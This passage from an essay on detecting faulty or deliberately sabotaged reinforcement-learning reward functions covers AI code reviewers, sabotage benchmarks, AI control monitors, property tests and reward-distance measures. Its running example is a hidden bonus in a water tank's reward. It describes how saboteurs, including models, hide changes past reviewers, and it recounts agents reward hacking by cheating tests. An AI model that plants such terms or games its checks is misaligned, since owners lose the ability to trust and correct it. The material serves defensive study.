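|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped sign in OpenAI's 2019 training | One training run | Raters and researchers | The model's behaviour |
| Zero contact forces in Ant and Humanoid | Until users reported it | Anyone who printed the measurements | A user who inspected the data |
| Contact cost always 0 in version 4 | About two years | Anyone, since the code is public | Not stated |
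| Reward that favoured creature metaphors | About four months after the first clear sign | Every ChatGPT user | The model's behaviour, then a comparison of rewards |
| Reward code that saw the chain of thought | The training of at least three models | Anthropic's staff | Not stated |

None of these accounts describes someone finding the mistake by reading the reward code, although two don't describe how it was found. The list underrepresents errors caught by reading, because a mistake that a reviewer catches before the code goes into use rarely gets a published account. The accounts therefore can't show how often review succeeds, but they do show that errors get past it at organisations with strong engineers and, in Gymnasium's case, thousands of outside users.

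People noticed an error quickly when it caused bizarre behaviour. A reader needs no baseline to see that explicit text is the wrong response to an innocent opening, but the goblins took months to notice because a single goblin in an answer seemed harmless. The missing contact cost produced no behaviour that looked wrong, since a simulated robot that lands too hard still walks.

Training can also reveal a weakness before staff know about it, because the learner tries so many things. OpenAI's *chain of thought monitoring* describes an agent that had to make a program's tests pass and found two ways to cheat that worked in nearly all of its training tasks. OpenAI's team noticed both during training. *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper on the same work, described manually watching agents for unintended behaviour as the only general strategy against reward hacking until then, and said this was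 unlikely to scale as the agents' work became more complex.

### Why tests missed them

A wrong reward is usually still a valid number, so the program doesn't crash, and a test that only checks whether the function runs will pass. For example, flipping the reward's sign leaves its type, shape and range of magnitudes unchanged, and a penalty stuck at 0 is also a valid number.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found tests of this limited kind, which checked only shapes, in fairseq, transformers and fast.ai, the three most popular repositories built on PyTorch in 2020. Thousands of copies of such frameworks existed, many of them private and with unclear review procedures. The libraries may have added better tests since then, so the finding is evidence only about common practice in 2020.

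Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also give a reason for the gap. When a model trains on graphics processors, the results depend on randomness in the hardware and operating system, so a test that expects an exact value may fail even when the code is correct. This reason applies less to a hand-written reward function like the tank's, because a test can check it for an exact value. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call on developers to review the functionality that every change adds and to design automated tests for malicious code.

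To test a reward's values, somebody must write down what is correct independently of the code. For the contact cost, the rule could have been "a robot that hits the ground hard must lose points". For Anthropic's error, it would have been "changing the reasoning must not change the reward", which Redwood suggests checking automatically. Testing these short rules would have exposed faults that instead survived for several models or years. The tank's owner also needs such a rule, for example "raising the water temperature within the permitted band must never increase the reward".

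Teams commonly accept a reward because the controller learned well with it. This is weak evidence that the reward is correct, since controllers also learned well on the faulty Gym tasks in many papers.

### Rewards that were wrong by design

A reward can also be flawed even when the code implements it correctly. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) wrote eight sanity checks and applied them to reward functions from published research on self-driving cars. They found flaws in nearly all of the reward functions. One check is whether the reward ranks outcomes as a sensible person would, with a safe arrival above standing still and standing still above a crash. Another is how often a car could crash before leaving it parked would earn a higher reward. These reward functions had appeared in leading journals and conferences, so expert reviewers presumably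 had the chance to read them.

The checks require little more than a calculator. They compare whole journeys, which is hard to do by reading the reward terms one at a time.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found a likely reason why experts miss such flaws. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, they watched experts design rewards for a small task. The experts tended to judge how good or bad each situation and action was on its own, while a learning algorithm maximises the total reward over time. Some of their rewards described the wrong task. The experiments also showed that a reward tuned by trial and error for one learning algorithm and its settings can work less well with another.

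A reviewer who thinks the same way would judge the tank's bonus by its 0.21 per step and never add up the long-run total.

### Accidents compared with sabotage

A saboteur can choose a mild version of an error, write a reassuring comment above it and run the project's tests first to see what they would miss. The person who accidentally flipped the sign in OpenAI's code did none of this, so a hidden bonus should on average last longer than an honest mistake of the same size.

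However, hardly anyone was looking for these errors. People used the Gym tasks to compare algorithms, and Redwood's estimate of a few hours suggests that Anthropic's error lasted because nobody had the job of finding it. An owner who worries about sabotage and assigns someone that job could do much better than this record, which shows what happens by default.

An accidental error that barely affects training, like the extra 5 points for a fallen robot, can also stay in the code indefinitely. A hidden bonus, however, has to change what the controller does, so it always leaves evidence in the machine's behaviour. How soon somebody notices depends on how odd the behaviour looks. The tank's bonus is more like the missing contact cost than the flipped sign, because the controller trains normally, the water is hot and the temperature stays within its limits. Without an independent figure for how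 much energy the tank ought to use, its owner should expect the bonus to go unnoticed for months or years.

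## What AI reviewers and monitors catch

Several of those errors lasted because nobody was assigned to look for them. An owner can assign that job to a language model, which reads every change within minutes. Many software teams already do this. The model's chance of catching the tank's bonus depends largely on what it is given besides the code, because the two added lines don't show how hot the owner wants the water.

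### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer's basic input is a *diff*, a list of the lines that a change adds and removes. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of language models as reviewers, defines the task as turning a diff, plus optional context such as surrounding files, into a list of findings. Each finding includes a file, a range of lines, a type, a severity and a description, and may suggest replacement code. The types are security, bug, architecture, performance and best practice. A reward term that runs correctly but makes a heater waste energy doesn't clearly fit any of these types.

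A useful finding about the tank would point to the two new lines and explain that 64 °C earns more reward than 60 °C once b exceeds 0.2. A model can't work that out from the diff, because the energy used at each temperature comes from the simulator.

Most early AI reviewers received only the diff and perhaps a few surrounding lines, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which describes the reviewer built into Codex, OpenAI's coding system. Limiting the context this way keeps reviews fast but hides how a change interacts with the rest of the program. When the team let GPT-5 search the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further.

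The reviewer may also receive a description of the change's purpose, usually written by its author. This helps the reviewer catch honest mistakes. But if the author is a saboteur, the description can't be trusted, so a reviewer looking for a hidden bonus needs one from somebody else.

As with a monitor's alarm threshold, somebody has to decide how sure the reviewer must be before it speaks up. For ordinary review comments, Trębacz and colleagues weigh the expected benefit against the cost of people's time:

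P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A comment is worth making when this is positive, which means that P(correct) must exceed

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (saving + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose an engineer needs 5 minutes to check a comment, a false alarm wastes another 5 through distraction, and catching a real fault saves an hour. The reviewer should then comment whenever it is more than 15% sure (10/65). If catching the fault would save 1,000 minutes, the threshold drops to about 1%.

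OpenAI chose to let its reviewer miss some faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass tools that waste their time. That is sensible for a company with thousands of changes a day. Reward functions change much less often, and a bad one can waste energy for years, so a plant owner should set a far lower threshold for flagging problems in the reward file. This is easy to set up because Codex accepts separate instructions for a repository or part of one.

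### From model critics to routine review

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested whether a model could review code better than paid contractors. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write criticism of Python code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one, so the researchers knew which bugs reviewers should find. Other contractors from the same pool, whose members had a median of five years' experience with Python, then reviewed the code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each example.

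Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The contractors made fewer comments, and some didn't know the programming library involved. But the models also reported more bugs that didn't exist. A long list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug as well as imaginary ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, deleting some and adding their own, caught about as many of the planted bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

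The critic also found problems in answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem in one of these answers, people who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem was serious. Without a critique, a second rater marked down answers rated flawless as severely only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, since the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

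McAleese and colleagues used short snippets with no other files, and their critic was never suitable for everyday use. By October 2025, its successor was reviewing every proposed change inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day from outside. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and to 46% of its comments on changes that Codex had written entirely by itself. The remaining 47% isn't a false-alarm rate, because an author can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one.

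A bigger problem with that measure, for anyone worried about sabotage, is that the code's author decides what to do about the comment. A saboteur would dismiss it by claiming that the term helps training. Comments on reward code should therefore go to someone other than the author, and nobody should dismiss them without that person's agreement.

Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), found 53.6% of the bugs behind the 1,000 most recent corrections when using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to its documentation. Human reviewers had missed all of these bugs. The sample excludes bugs that people caught, so it can't show whether AI or human reviewers are better, but it suggests that an AI reviewer is worth having as a second reader.

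The same documentation puts false positives well under 20%, based on limited manual checks, and calls most of them debatable. Some kernel maintainers find the rate higher. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) reports that Andrew Morton, who wants to make the tool mandatory for memory-management code, cited a hit rate of about 60%. Lorenzo Stoakes replied that this counts reviews, not comments. For example, if ten reviews contain three comments each, and six of those reviews have one correct comment while the rest have none, the hit rate is 60% by review but only 20% by comment.

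Published improvements in false alarms are also hard to interpret without the actual rates. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that false-positive rates fell by more than half during the trial of its security scanner, which could mean a fall from 60% to 29% or from 10% to 4%.

An AI reviewer also changes what people look at. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which reviewers with AI help reported more minor problems but no more serious ones. Someone who has just dealt with four comments about variable names in a reward file may feel that the file has already been reviewed.

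### Correct code that the model rejects

An owner could ask a model whether the reward code does what it should. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked models this kind of question about more than 700 small programming tasks. Each task had a written requirement, a correct function and a buggy one. The models judged each function by reading it, without running it.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejected more than 93% of the buggy functions, but it also rejected between 26% and 62% of the correct ones, depending on the set of tasks and the wording of the question. The other models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two smaller open models, all now old.

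Asking AI reviewers to explain their verdicts often made their judgments worse. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26% of correct functions when it had to answer only yes or no, and 59% when it also had to explain. The share of buggy functions it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero. Asking for an explanation mostly made the model stricter, much as lowering an alarm's threshold would have.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of these wrong rejections by the reason the model gave. In 48%, the reason was faulty logic, often without an example that would show the fault. In another 14%, it was an invented requirement. A reviewer of reward code should therefore have to name two situations and give the reward for each, as in "Holding 64 °C earns −0.99 per step and holding 60 °C earns −1.00", so that anyone can check the claim. A warning that "this term may cause unintended behaviour" is not enough, because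 it is true of almost any reward function.

These results concern accidental faults. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) tested deliberate ones, giving 208 malicious changes to six combinations of reviewing tool and model, and found detection rates from 29% to 79%. AI control is the study of how to use models safely even if they might work against their users. In most experiments in this field, monitors have caught attacks by models about as capable as themselves.

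### Nine research codebases, honest or sabotaged

Auditing Sabotage Bench, which Redwood Research published in April 2026, is closer to reward code because its sabotage changes the results of machine-learning experiments. It contains nine codebases based on published papers. The honest version of each codebase reproduces the paper's main finding. Each also has one or two sabotaged versions that produce a different finding while still appearing to follow the paper's method.

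One of the papers shows that a language model instructed to like owls can pass the preference to another model through sequences of numbers unrelated to owls. The sabotaged version used different animals and 1,000 training samples instead of 10,000, and the effect disappeared. A researcher short of time might have made either choice in good faith.

Each auditor received a paper and its code, which had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. The auditor gave a probability of sabotage and a ranked list of five proposed fixes. The probabilities determine the AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The fixes show whether the auditor found the actual fault, since an auditor can suspect a sabotaged project for the wrong reason.

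Redwood tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 as auditors, giving them the paper alone, the paper and the code, or both plus the ability to run experiments. Human auditors had 15 minutes with the paper and an hour and 45 minutes with the code. They could run experiments and use language models, and they started with an audit that GPT-5.2 had written.

| Auditor and type of sabotage | AUROC | Correct fix ranked first | Correct fix among the five |
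|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sabotage planted by a person | 0.77 | 42% | 53% |
| People with AI help, sabotage planted by a person | 0.68 | 38% | 54% |
| Best model results, sabotage planted by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.80 | 68% | 73% |

Gemini scored 0.77 on sabotage planted by a person, the best of the three models. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate would catch about 41% of the sabotage using Gemini's scores and about 27% using human reviewers' scores. The real scores didn't fit bell curves neatly, so both percentages are rough.

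People located the fault about as often as Gemini did, but their AUROC was lower, at least partly because they used the probability scale differently from one another. Suppose a trusting auditor gives an honest project 20% and a sabotaged one 40%, while a suspicious auditor gives them 60% and 90%. Each ranks the two projects correctly, but when their scores are pooled, the trusting auditor's sabotaged project falls below the suspicious auditor's honest one, and the AUROC drops from 1.0 to 0.75. An owner can avoid this by comparing each reviewer's score with that reviewer's own scores for earlier changes.

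The human auditors said they relied heavily on language models to understand the code and find the fault, so their result does not measure unaided skill. They also said two hours was short, and some said the models were poor at judging whether a design decision was good.

Sabotage planted by a model was about as hard to tell from honest work as sabotage planted by a person, but auditors located the model's sabotage more often. That is mildly good news for owners who let language models write their rewards, though about a quarter of the faults were still not on the best auditor's list of five.

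The results come from only nine codebases and could change with different ones. The saboteurs could also rerun an experiment until their change had the desired effect, which a real saboteur may not be able to do. Most of their ideas failed at first because small changes tend not to affect the results of machine-learning experiments much. Someone hiding a bonus in reward code may also need trial runs, and an owner who records every training run, including abandoned ones, would have evidence of them.

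### Logic errors, design choices and harmless oddities

The averages combine very different results for different kinds of sabotage. When the sabotage was a logic error, such as a mistake in a formula, Gemini almost always included the correct fix among its five proposed fixes. Design choices were much harder. For four of them, every auditor, human or model, included the correct fix less than 20% of the time. Some of these choices were reasonable in themselves but made the experiment give the wrong result.

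Bugs and strange choices in honest research code also drew suspicion. Gemini flagged nearly everything, and often gave probabilities above 90% or below 20% although it was instructed to give more moderate ones. GPT-5.2 and the human reviewers also leaned towards suspicion, with most of their probabilities above 50%.

Claude Opus 4.6 erred in the other direction. It tended to treat oddities as reasonable decisions, and it usually put the probability of sabotage below 50%, even when it had proposed the correct fix. An alarm set at 50% would therefore have missed most of the cases in which the model had found the fault.

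For reward code, the remedy is to have the reviewer list every term that would change the controller's behaviour and describe the change, instead of asking about sabotage. A person who knows the plant can then decide whether each change is welcome. The question of sabotage can be dropped because an owner can reject a term without proving intent. The list will be longer, but it should still fit on a page because a typical reward function has only a handful of terms.

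A reward weight looks like the kind of design choice that is hard to review. In the tank example, b = 0.21 conflicts only with the owner's wishes, which aren't in the repository unless somebody wrote them down there. The legitimate constants beside it also look odd, but they are harmless.

The tank's reward code is easier to review than those research projects, though, for two reasons. An auditor of a research codebase has to find one bad decision among hundreds, while the tank's reviewer has only a few lines to check. A reviewer can also often calculate the effect of a reward term. A model with access to the simulator could compare 1.2 with 1.0 units of energy in seconds, whereas a human reviewer may never think to do so. The comparison would show that the term makes the tank run hotter, but not whether anyone minds the extra heat.

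### What a written specification adds

If the difficulty is missing information, supplying it should help. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) measured how much in *SciCoQA*, where a research paper serves as the specification for its code. They collected 92 real cases in which the paper and code disagreed, mostly in artificial intelligence, and had GPT-5 create another 543. About a quarter of the real cases concern the loss function. In one, the paper penalises a quantity when it is negative, but the code penalises it when it is positive. This is similar to the tank example, where a plus sign should have been a minus.

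The eight best models found on average 39.9% of the real mismatches when given both the paper and the code, and 20.8% when given only the code, so having the specification nearly doubled detection. It might help even more in catching a bonus planted in private code. Some of these models had probably seen the papers during training and could partly remember them even when given only the code, but no model has seen the tank owner's wishes.

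Even with the paper, the best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found only 46.7% of the real cases, partly because the inputs were long. Across all 635 cases, GPT-5 found 77.5% of the mismatches when the relevant code was in the first 32,000 tokens (fragments of words) of its input, and 50.7% when it came after the first 131,000. A 40-line reward function takes up a few hundred tokens, so an owner should put it and its specification first and let the model look up the rest.

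False alarms were less of a problem. Baumgärtner and Gurevych took 20 papers and checked the model reports that matched no known mismatch. They found that 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 86% of GPT-5's were correct. These figures look far better than the rejection rates in Jin and Chen's experiment, but the models there had to judge every function, whereas here they could report only what they were confident about. A reported mismatch therefore deserves attention, but an empty report is weak evidence that the code is clean.

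The tank's bonus is the kind of mismatch that the models found hardest to catch, where the code contains something important that the paper never mentions. The same eight models found on average 40% of these mismatches, compared with 59% of the steps that the paper described and the code left out, and 52% of the steps that the code carried out differently. (These averages include the mismatches that GPT-5 created.) Additions are harder to catch because an extra line isn't suspicious in itself. Everything in the paper should appear in the code, but code always contains plenty that no paper would mention.

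This problem can't be avoided for a whole research project, but it can be for a reward function, because the specification can be complete. The tank's specification could read: "The reward has two terms, minus the energy used and minus 10 outside 58 to 65 °C. Any other term is an error." Because of the last sentence, a bonus above 63 °C contradicts the specification. This turns a hard design question into the sort of logic error that Gemini almost always located.

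Checking the paper against the code and the code against the paper also helps. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides this work among several copies of a model. Some take each claim in the paper and look for it in the code. Others start from notable pieces of code and look for them in the paper, which is the direction that exposes an unmentioned reward term. On the real cases from *SciCoQA*, GPT-5.4 found 58.7% of the mismatches in a single pass and 80.4% with the two-way method, while processing only 7% more text. Averaged across four models, the gain was largest for code that the paper never mentioned, at 28.5 percentage points.

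A cruder two-way version also caught 75%, but about a quarter of its reports were wrong. Many of these were about trivial setup code, and others came from a model reading more into the paper than it contained. Liu and colleagues added a filter for unimportant code and a round of questions between the copies, which cut the share of wrong reports to about 6%. Trivial code should cause fewer wrong reports in a reward function, where nearly every line affects what the controller learns.

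These experiments don't establish whether reviewers would catch a wrong reward weight. Baumgärtner and Gurevych excluded wrong default settings whenever a user could switch the code to the values in the paper, and reward weights are often settings of that kind. So the tank's specification should list the reward terms and their weights, and the reviewer should read the settings file that training loads.

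The specification and the reward must also have independent authors, or both could contain the same fault, which is the risk in LEARN-Opt. The owner or plant engineer needs to write only a few sentences, which is much less work than reading the code.

### Stronger models and the tank's bonus

The most capable models in these tests were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their developers have since released stronger models, so current detection rates are probably higher. Models became noticeably better at catching logic errors during Redwood's project. GPT-5.4's single-pass result also exceeds the best one in *SciCoQA*, although the two aren't strictly comparable because a different model graded the answers.

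Better models will help less when nobody has explained a reward weight. They can read the simulator, do the arithmetic and describe exactly what the controller would learn, but they can't tell that the owner prefers 60 °C if nobody documented it. A guess that the owner wants to save energy might be correct, but it would be wrong for a plant that keeps its water hot for hygiene.

These estimates for the tank are judgments, because there are no tests on reward functions to base them on. An AI reviewer that sees only the diff would probably describe the new term accurately and let it pass, or mention it among several minor doubts. If the reviewer also has the simulator and is told to report changes in behaviour, it should usually work out that the tank will run hotter. Whether the bonus is caught then depends on the person who reads the report. If given a complete specification written by somebody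 else, a current model would probably catch the bonus at least four times out of five.

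## Running the reward function instead of reading it

Someone who runs the tank's reward function only has to notice that it returns −0.99 for a step that should have earned −1.20, whereas a reviewer who reads the code has to decide whether the bonus is a good idea. Most reward functions are easy to test this way because they are short programs that take a few measurements and return one number. But someone has to know something about what that number should be.

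### Logging each term

The easiest test is to have the training program record each reward term separately and plot the averages over training. Suppose b = 0.21 and the tank's controller spends half its time at each temperature early in training. The energy term then averages −1.10, the bonus +0.105 and the total −0.995. By the end, the water is always at 64 °C and the averages are −1.20, +0.21 and −0.99. The total has improved while the energy term has become worse. Once the water stays within the permitted band, a run without a hidden bonus can't produce that pattern, because energy is the only term left.

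At the end of training, the bonus makes up 15% of the reward by size (0.21 out of 1.41), enough to notice on a plot. But a term's share of the reward is a poor measure of its effect on behaviour. A constant term of 5 points per step would make up about 80% of the reward but, in a task that never ends, wouldn't change what the controller does. A better plot would show how much each term differs between two behaviours. Between the two temperatures, the bonus differs by 0.21 and energy by 0.20.

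Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a bonus in their own reward function and logged it separately from the main score. They trained a small language model to write answers, which a larger model scored against a list of criteria. A second judge added 0.5 whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The researchers could see when the small model began to exploit the bonus, because the total reward kept rising while the score on the criteria stalled or fell.

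The model learned to collect the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It never did in the other two, perhaps because it rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance. A reward term that stays at zero throughout a log has not affected that controller, but it could still take effect in a longer run.

An AI agent that read the logs of those six runs detected the problem in all of them by comparing early answers with late ones, even though it saw only total scores, the task instructions and criteria, and the model's answers. The best version's estimate of when the problem began was, on average, within 20 steps of Wang and colleagues' own. Simpler monitors that judged each step in isolation missed the problem in three of the six runs. All six runs contained a learned bonus, so they can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate. For the tank, the same method would compare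 early water temperatures with late ones.

Logging by term relies on the code's own division into terms, so it can miss a fault inside one of them. If the code miscalculates energy at high temperatures, the error is part of the energy term and the plot has no extra line. The owner should therefore take the energy figure from the simulator or a meter, not from the reward code.

### Property tests

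*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing the reward on its own before training, since a broken environment can still produce an impressive learning curve. Its example takes 100 random actions and checks that the measurements stay in their declared range and that the reward is an ordinary number, so it would not catch the tank's bonus.

A *property test* states a rule that the reward must always obey, and then tries to break the rule with random inputs. The tank's owner might choose "using more energy for equal comfort never pays more":

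```python
def test_extra_energy_never_pays():
    for _ in range(1000):
        t1 = uniform(58, 65)      # any two temperatures in the
        t2 = uniform(58, 65)      # band are equally comfortable
        energy = uniform(0, 2)
        extra  = uniform(0, 1)
        assert reward(t2, energy + extra) <= reward(t1, energy)
```

Without the bonus, the reward function always passes the test. The bonus makes it fail whenever t2 is above 63 °C, t1 is not, and the extra energy is less than 0.21. That happens in about 4% of random trials (2/7 × 5/7 × 0.21), so a thousand trials are practically certain to expose the bonus.

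The result depends on what "equal comfort" means. A programmer could easily take it to mean the same temperature and use t1 in both calls. Then either both calls would include the bonus or neither would, so the sabotaged function would always pass. The owner has to say that 60 and 64 °C are equally good, because the code doesn't contain that fact.

Rules about single steps also miss faults that appear only in the total reward. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) describes faults that researchers planted in small control tasks. In one, they cut the reward for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5. The code has no error and 1.5 is a valid reward, but staying near the small treasures now earns more reward than crossing the grid to the large one. Diagnosing such a fault means working out what behaviour the rewards lead to. A property test can check this if it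 compares whole runs, for instance by requiring that a day at 60 °C earn more than a day at 64 °C.

Some test failures will be false alarms. For example, a plant that heats its water to 64 °C once a week for hygiene may have a legitimate reward term that breaks the rule. Its owner then has to add the exception to the test, which leaves a written reason for the term.

### A second version of the reward

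A property test can only check rules that somebody thought of. Comparing the function with a complete second version avoids that limit. To keep the two versions independent, someone who hasn't seen the code writes the second one from the owner's specification. A program then runs both on the same stored training steps and lists every step where they disagree. If a bonus affects 0.1% of 10 million steps, the list has 10,000 entries, though a single entry would be enough to expose the bonus. For the tank, every entry would show water above 63 °C and a difference of exactly b, so the owner would also know where to look.

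In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested this method on *verifiers*, programs that reward a language model for correct answers. He wrote a faulty and a strict verifier each for arithmetic, requests to other software, and short programs, then ran each pair on the same generated answers. The faulty versions accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong answers, and the strict versions accepted none. This is close to the best case for the method, because Ray planted the faults and wrote the strict versions himself.

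His tests of existing software show how such a comparison can be misread. One widely available tool for checking data formats accepted none of 80 bad requests, but only because it couldn't parse any of them, so it never checked their content. An owner should likewise confirm that both reward functions ran on every step, and that the steps included water at all the permitted temperatures, before taking an empty list of mismatches as evidence that the functions agree.

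Two honest versions will usually produce mismatches the first time they are compared, too. In Khan and colleagues' immersion-heater reward, one programmer might count the electricity drawn and another the heat delivered. The energy penalty would then differ on every step with the heater on, which could be millions of steps, but a plot of the difference against each measurement would show their common cause. The owner then states in the specification which quantity to count and runs the comparison again. Rounding can also cause differences of around a trillionth, so the program should ignore anything that small.

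### Which steps to test

A test can find a bonus only if its inputs include the condition that triggers it. Suppose a fraction p of random states meets the condition. One sample misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, that has to equal 0.05:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. If 1 in 10,000 states meets the condition, the test needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding one, or about 46,000 for a 99% chance. Conversely, 30,000 random samples without a mismatch suggest that fewer than 1 in 10,000 states are affected.

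A bonus limited to a few states still matters if the controller spends all its time in them. Stored training steps are the better sample because they contain the rewards that shaped the policy, and a bonus appears more often as the controller learns to seek it out. Checking every stored step also removes the risk that a sample of the log misses the bonus.

The most important exception is a change tested before training, when the reviewer has only logs from the old reward. If the old controller kept the water at 60 °C, its log may contain almost no steps above 63 °C, and the new bonus will produce few mismatches or none. To address this, the reviewer can do a trial training run with the changed reward and repeat the comparison on the new log. Testing random states also helps.

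Stored steps also can't be trusted if the suspect code wrote the log, since it could record false measurements or leave steps out. The simulator or another program outside the code author's control should record the steps. Some training programs keep only recent steps in a *replay buffer*, which overwrites the oldest steps when full. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists lost or overwritten timestamps and scenario labels among the faults worth testing for.

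The comparison should use the final reward that the learning algorithm received, because a program that rescales rewards after the reward function returns them could add a bonus. The rewards must also be reproducible from the logged inputs. If rerunning the function on the same step gives a different reward, the function depends on something that nobody recorded, and the owner should find out what it is before approving the function.

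### Removing a term and retraining

The most direct of these tests also takes the most resources. An engineer deletes one term, trains a new controller and compares its behaviour with the old one's. Without the bonus, the tank settles at 60 °C and uses 1.0 unit of energy per step instead of 1.2. The engineer can see this difference without a specification, but has to judge which controller is better.

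Two training runs with identical code can end differently, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar's did, so a fair comparison needs several runs of each version. Testing four terms with five runs each, plus five runs of the full reward, takes 25 training runs. That many may take only an afternoon for a water tank and be far too many for a power grid, where an owner might retrain only to test terms that nobody could explain.

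The result also covers only the conditions in which the controllers ran. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers place A to B and B to C, and a reward that ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on that reward correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice. Similarly, retraining in a simulated summer won't reveal a term that affects the tank only in freezing weather.

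### Distances between reward functions

Sometimes a reward function has no second version that it should match exactly. For example, one written by a system like Eureka may look nothing like an expert's and still train a better controller. Researchers have developed distance measures for reward functions that ignore differences that don't matter. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that such a distance can be zero for two functions that return different numbers but have the same best policies.

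EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced, ignores potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number and the addition of a constant. It first converts each reward R into a standard form:

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

E is an average over random states S and S′ and a random action A, and it cancels any shaping. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

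In a simple tank where the reward depends only on the temperature reached, the standard form is the reward minus its average. The honest rewards of −1.0 and −1.2 become +0.1 and −0.1. With b = 0.21, the rewards of −1.0 and −0.99 become −0.005 and +0.005. The correlation is −1 and the distance is 1, because the bonus has reversed the ranking. Now add a third temperature outside the permitted band, where a step earns −11, and sample all three equally often:

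| Change to the tank's reward | EPIC distance, 60 and 64 °C only | EPIC distance with the third temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.10, harmless | 0 | 0.004 |
| Bonus of 0.21, moves the tank | 1 | 0.009 |
| Shaping with Φ = 10, harmless | 0 | 0 |

The large penalty now dominates the correlation, so the harmful bonus looks almost the same as the harmless one. Comparing the two functions directly would still show a difference of 0.21 at 64 °C.

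Comparing rewards on sampled steps can also miss rare differences. Gleave and colleagues built a maze reward called Mirage that matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does, which is effectively a hidden bonus. On steps from an agent that moved at random, the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017, smaller than the 0.036 for a learned reward that trained agents almost as well as the true one. On steps from an expert, it was 0.00005, no larger than the estimate for the true reward compared with itself. But agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on average, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. A sample that mixed random and expert moves reached the spot more often and gave a distance of 0.397.

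EPIC guarantees that a small distance means a small loss, but the guarantee weakens as the sample becomes less like the trained controller's behaviour. If a controller spends all its time on steps that make up 0.1% of the sample, the guarantee allows a loss a thousand times larger than it would with a perfectly matched sample.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, objected that EPIC compares rewards on impossible steps, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. Their DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) also ignores shaping and scale, but it computes the standard form using next states drawn from a model of the environment, so most of the steps it uses could happen. This matters mainly for rewards learned by neural networks, which can return nonsense for situations unlike their training data. A handwritten function like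 the tank's gives a sensible answer even for water that heats up by 40 degrees in one step.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, is a family of distances that also ignores how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes, as long as the average stays the same. One version replaces each reward with the average of

R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)

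where V(s) is the expected total from state s under some fixed policy. It then divides each result by its overall size and measures the gap between the two. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and the actual loss from training on the wrong reward was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for STARC.

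Even if it were computed exactly, a distance of this kind would be small for the tank, because STARC's guarantee measures the loss against the whole range from the best policy to the worst. With the third temperature included, that range is 1,000 (from −100 to −1,100), and the owner loses 20 to the bonus, or 2%. Estimates are also noisy. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, when the true distance was zero. Adding a second target, which resembles a hidden bonus, gave 1.26. The order was right, but nobody could have chosen an alarm threshold in advance. Distances are useful for ranking many candidate rewards, but an owner looking for one planted term would do better to read the list of individual differences.

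### Ranking whole runs

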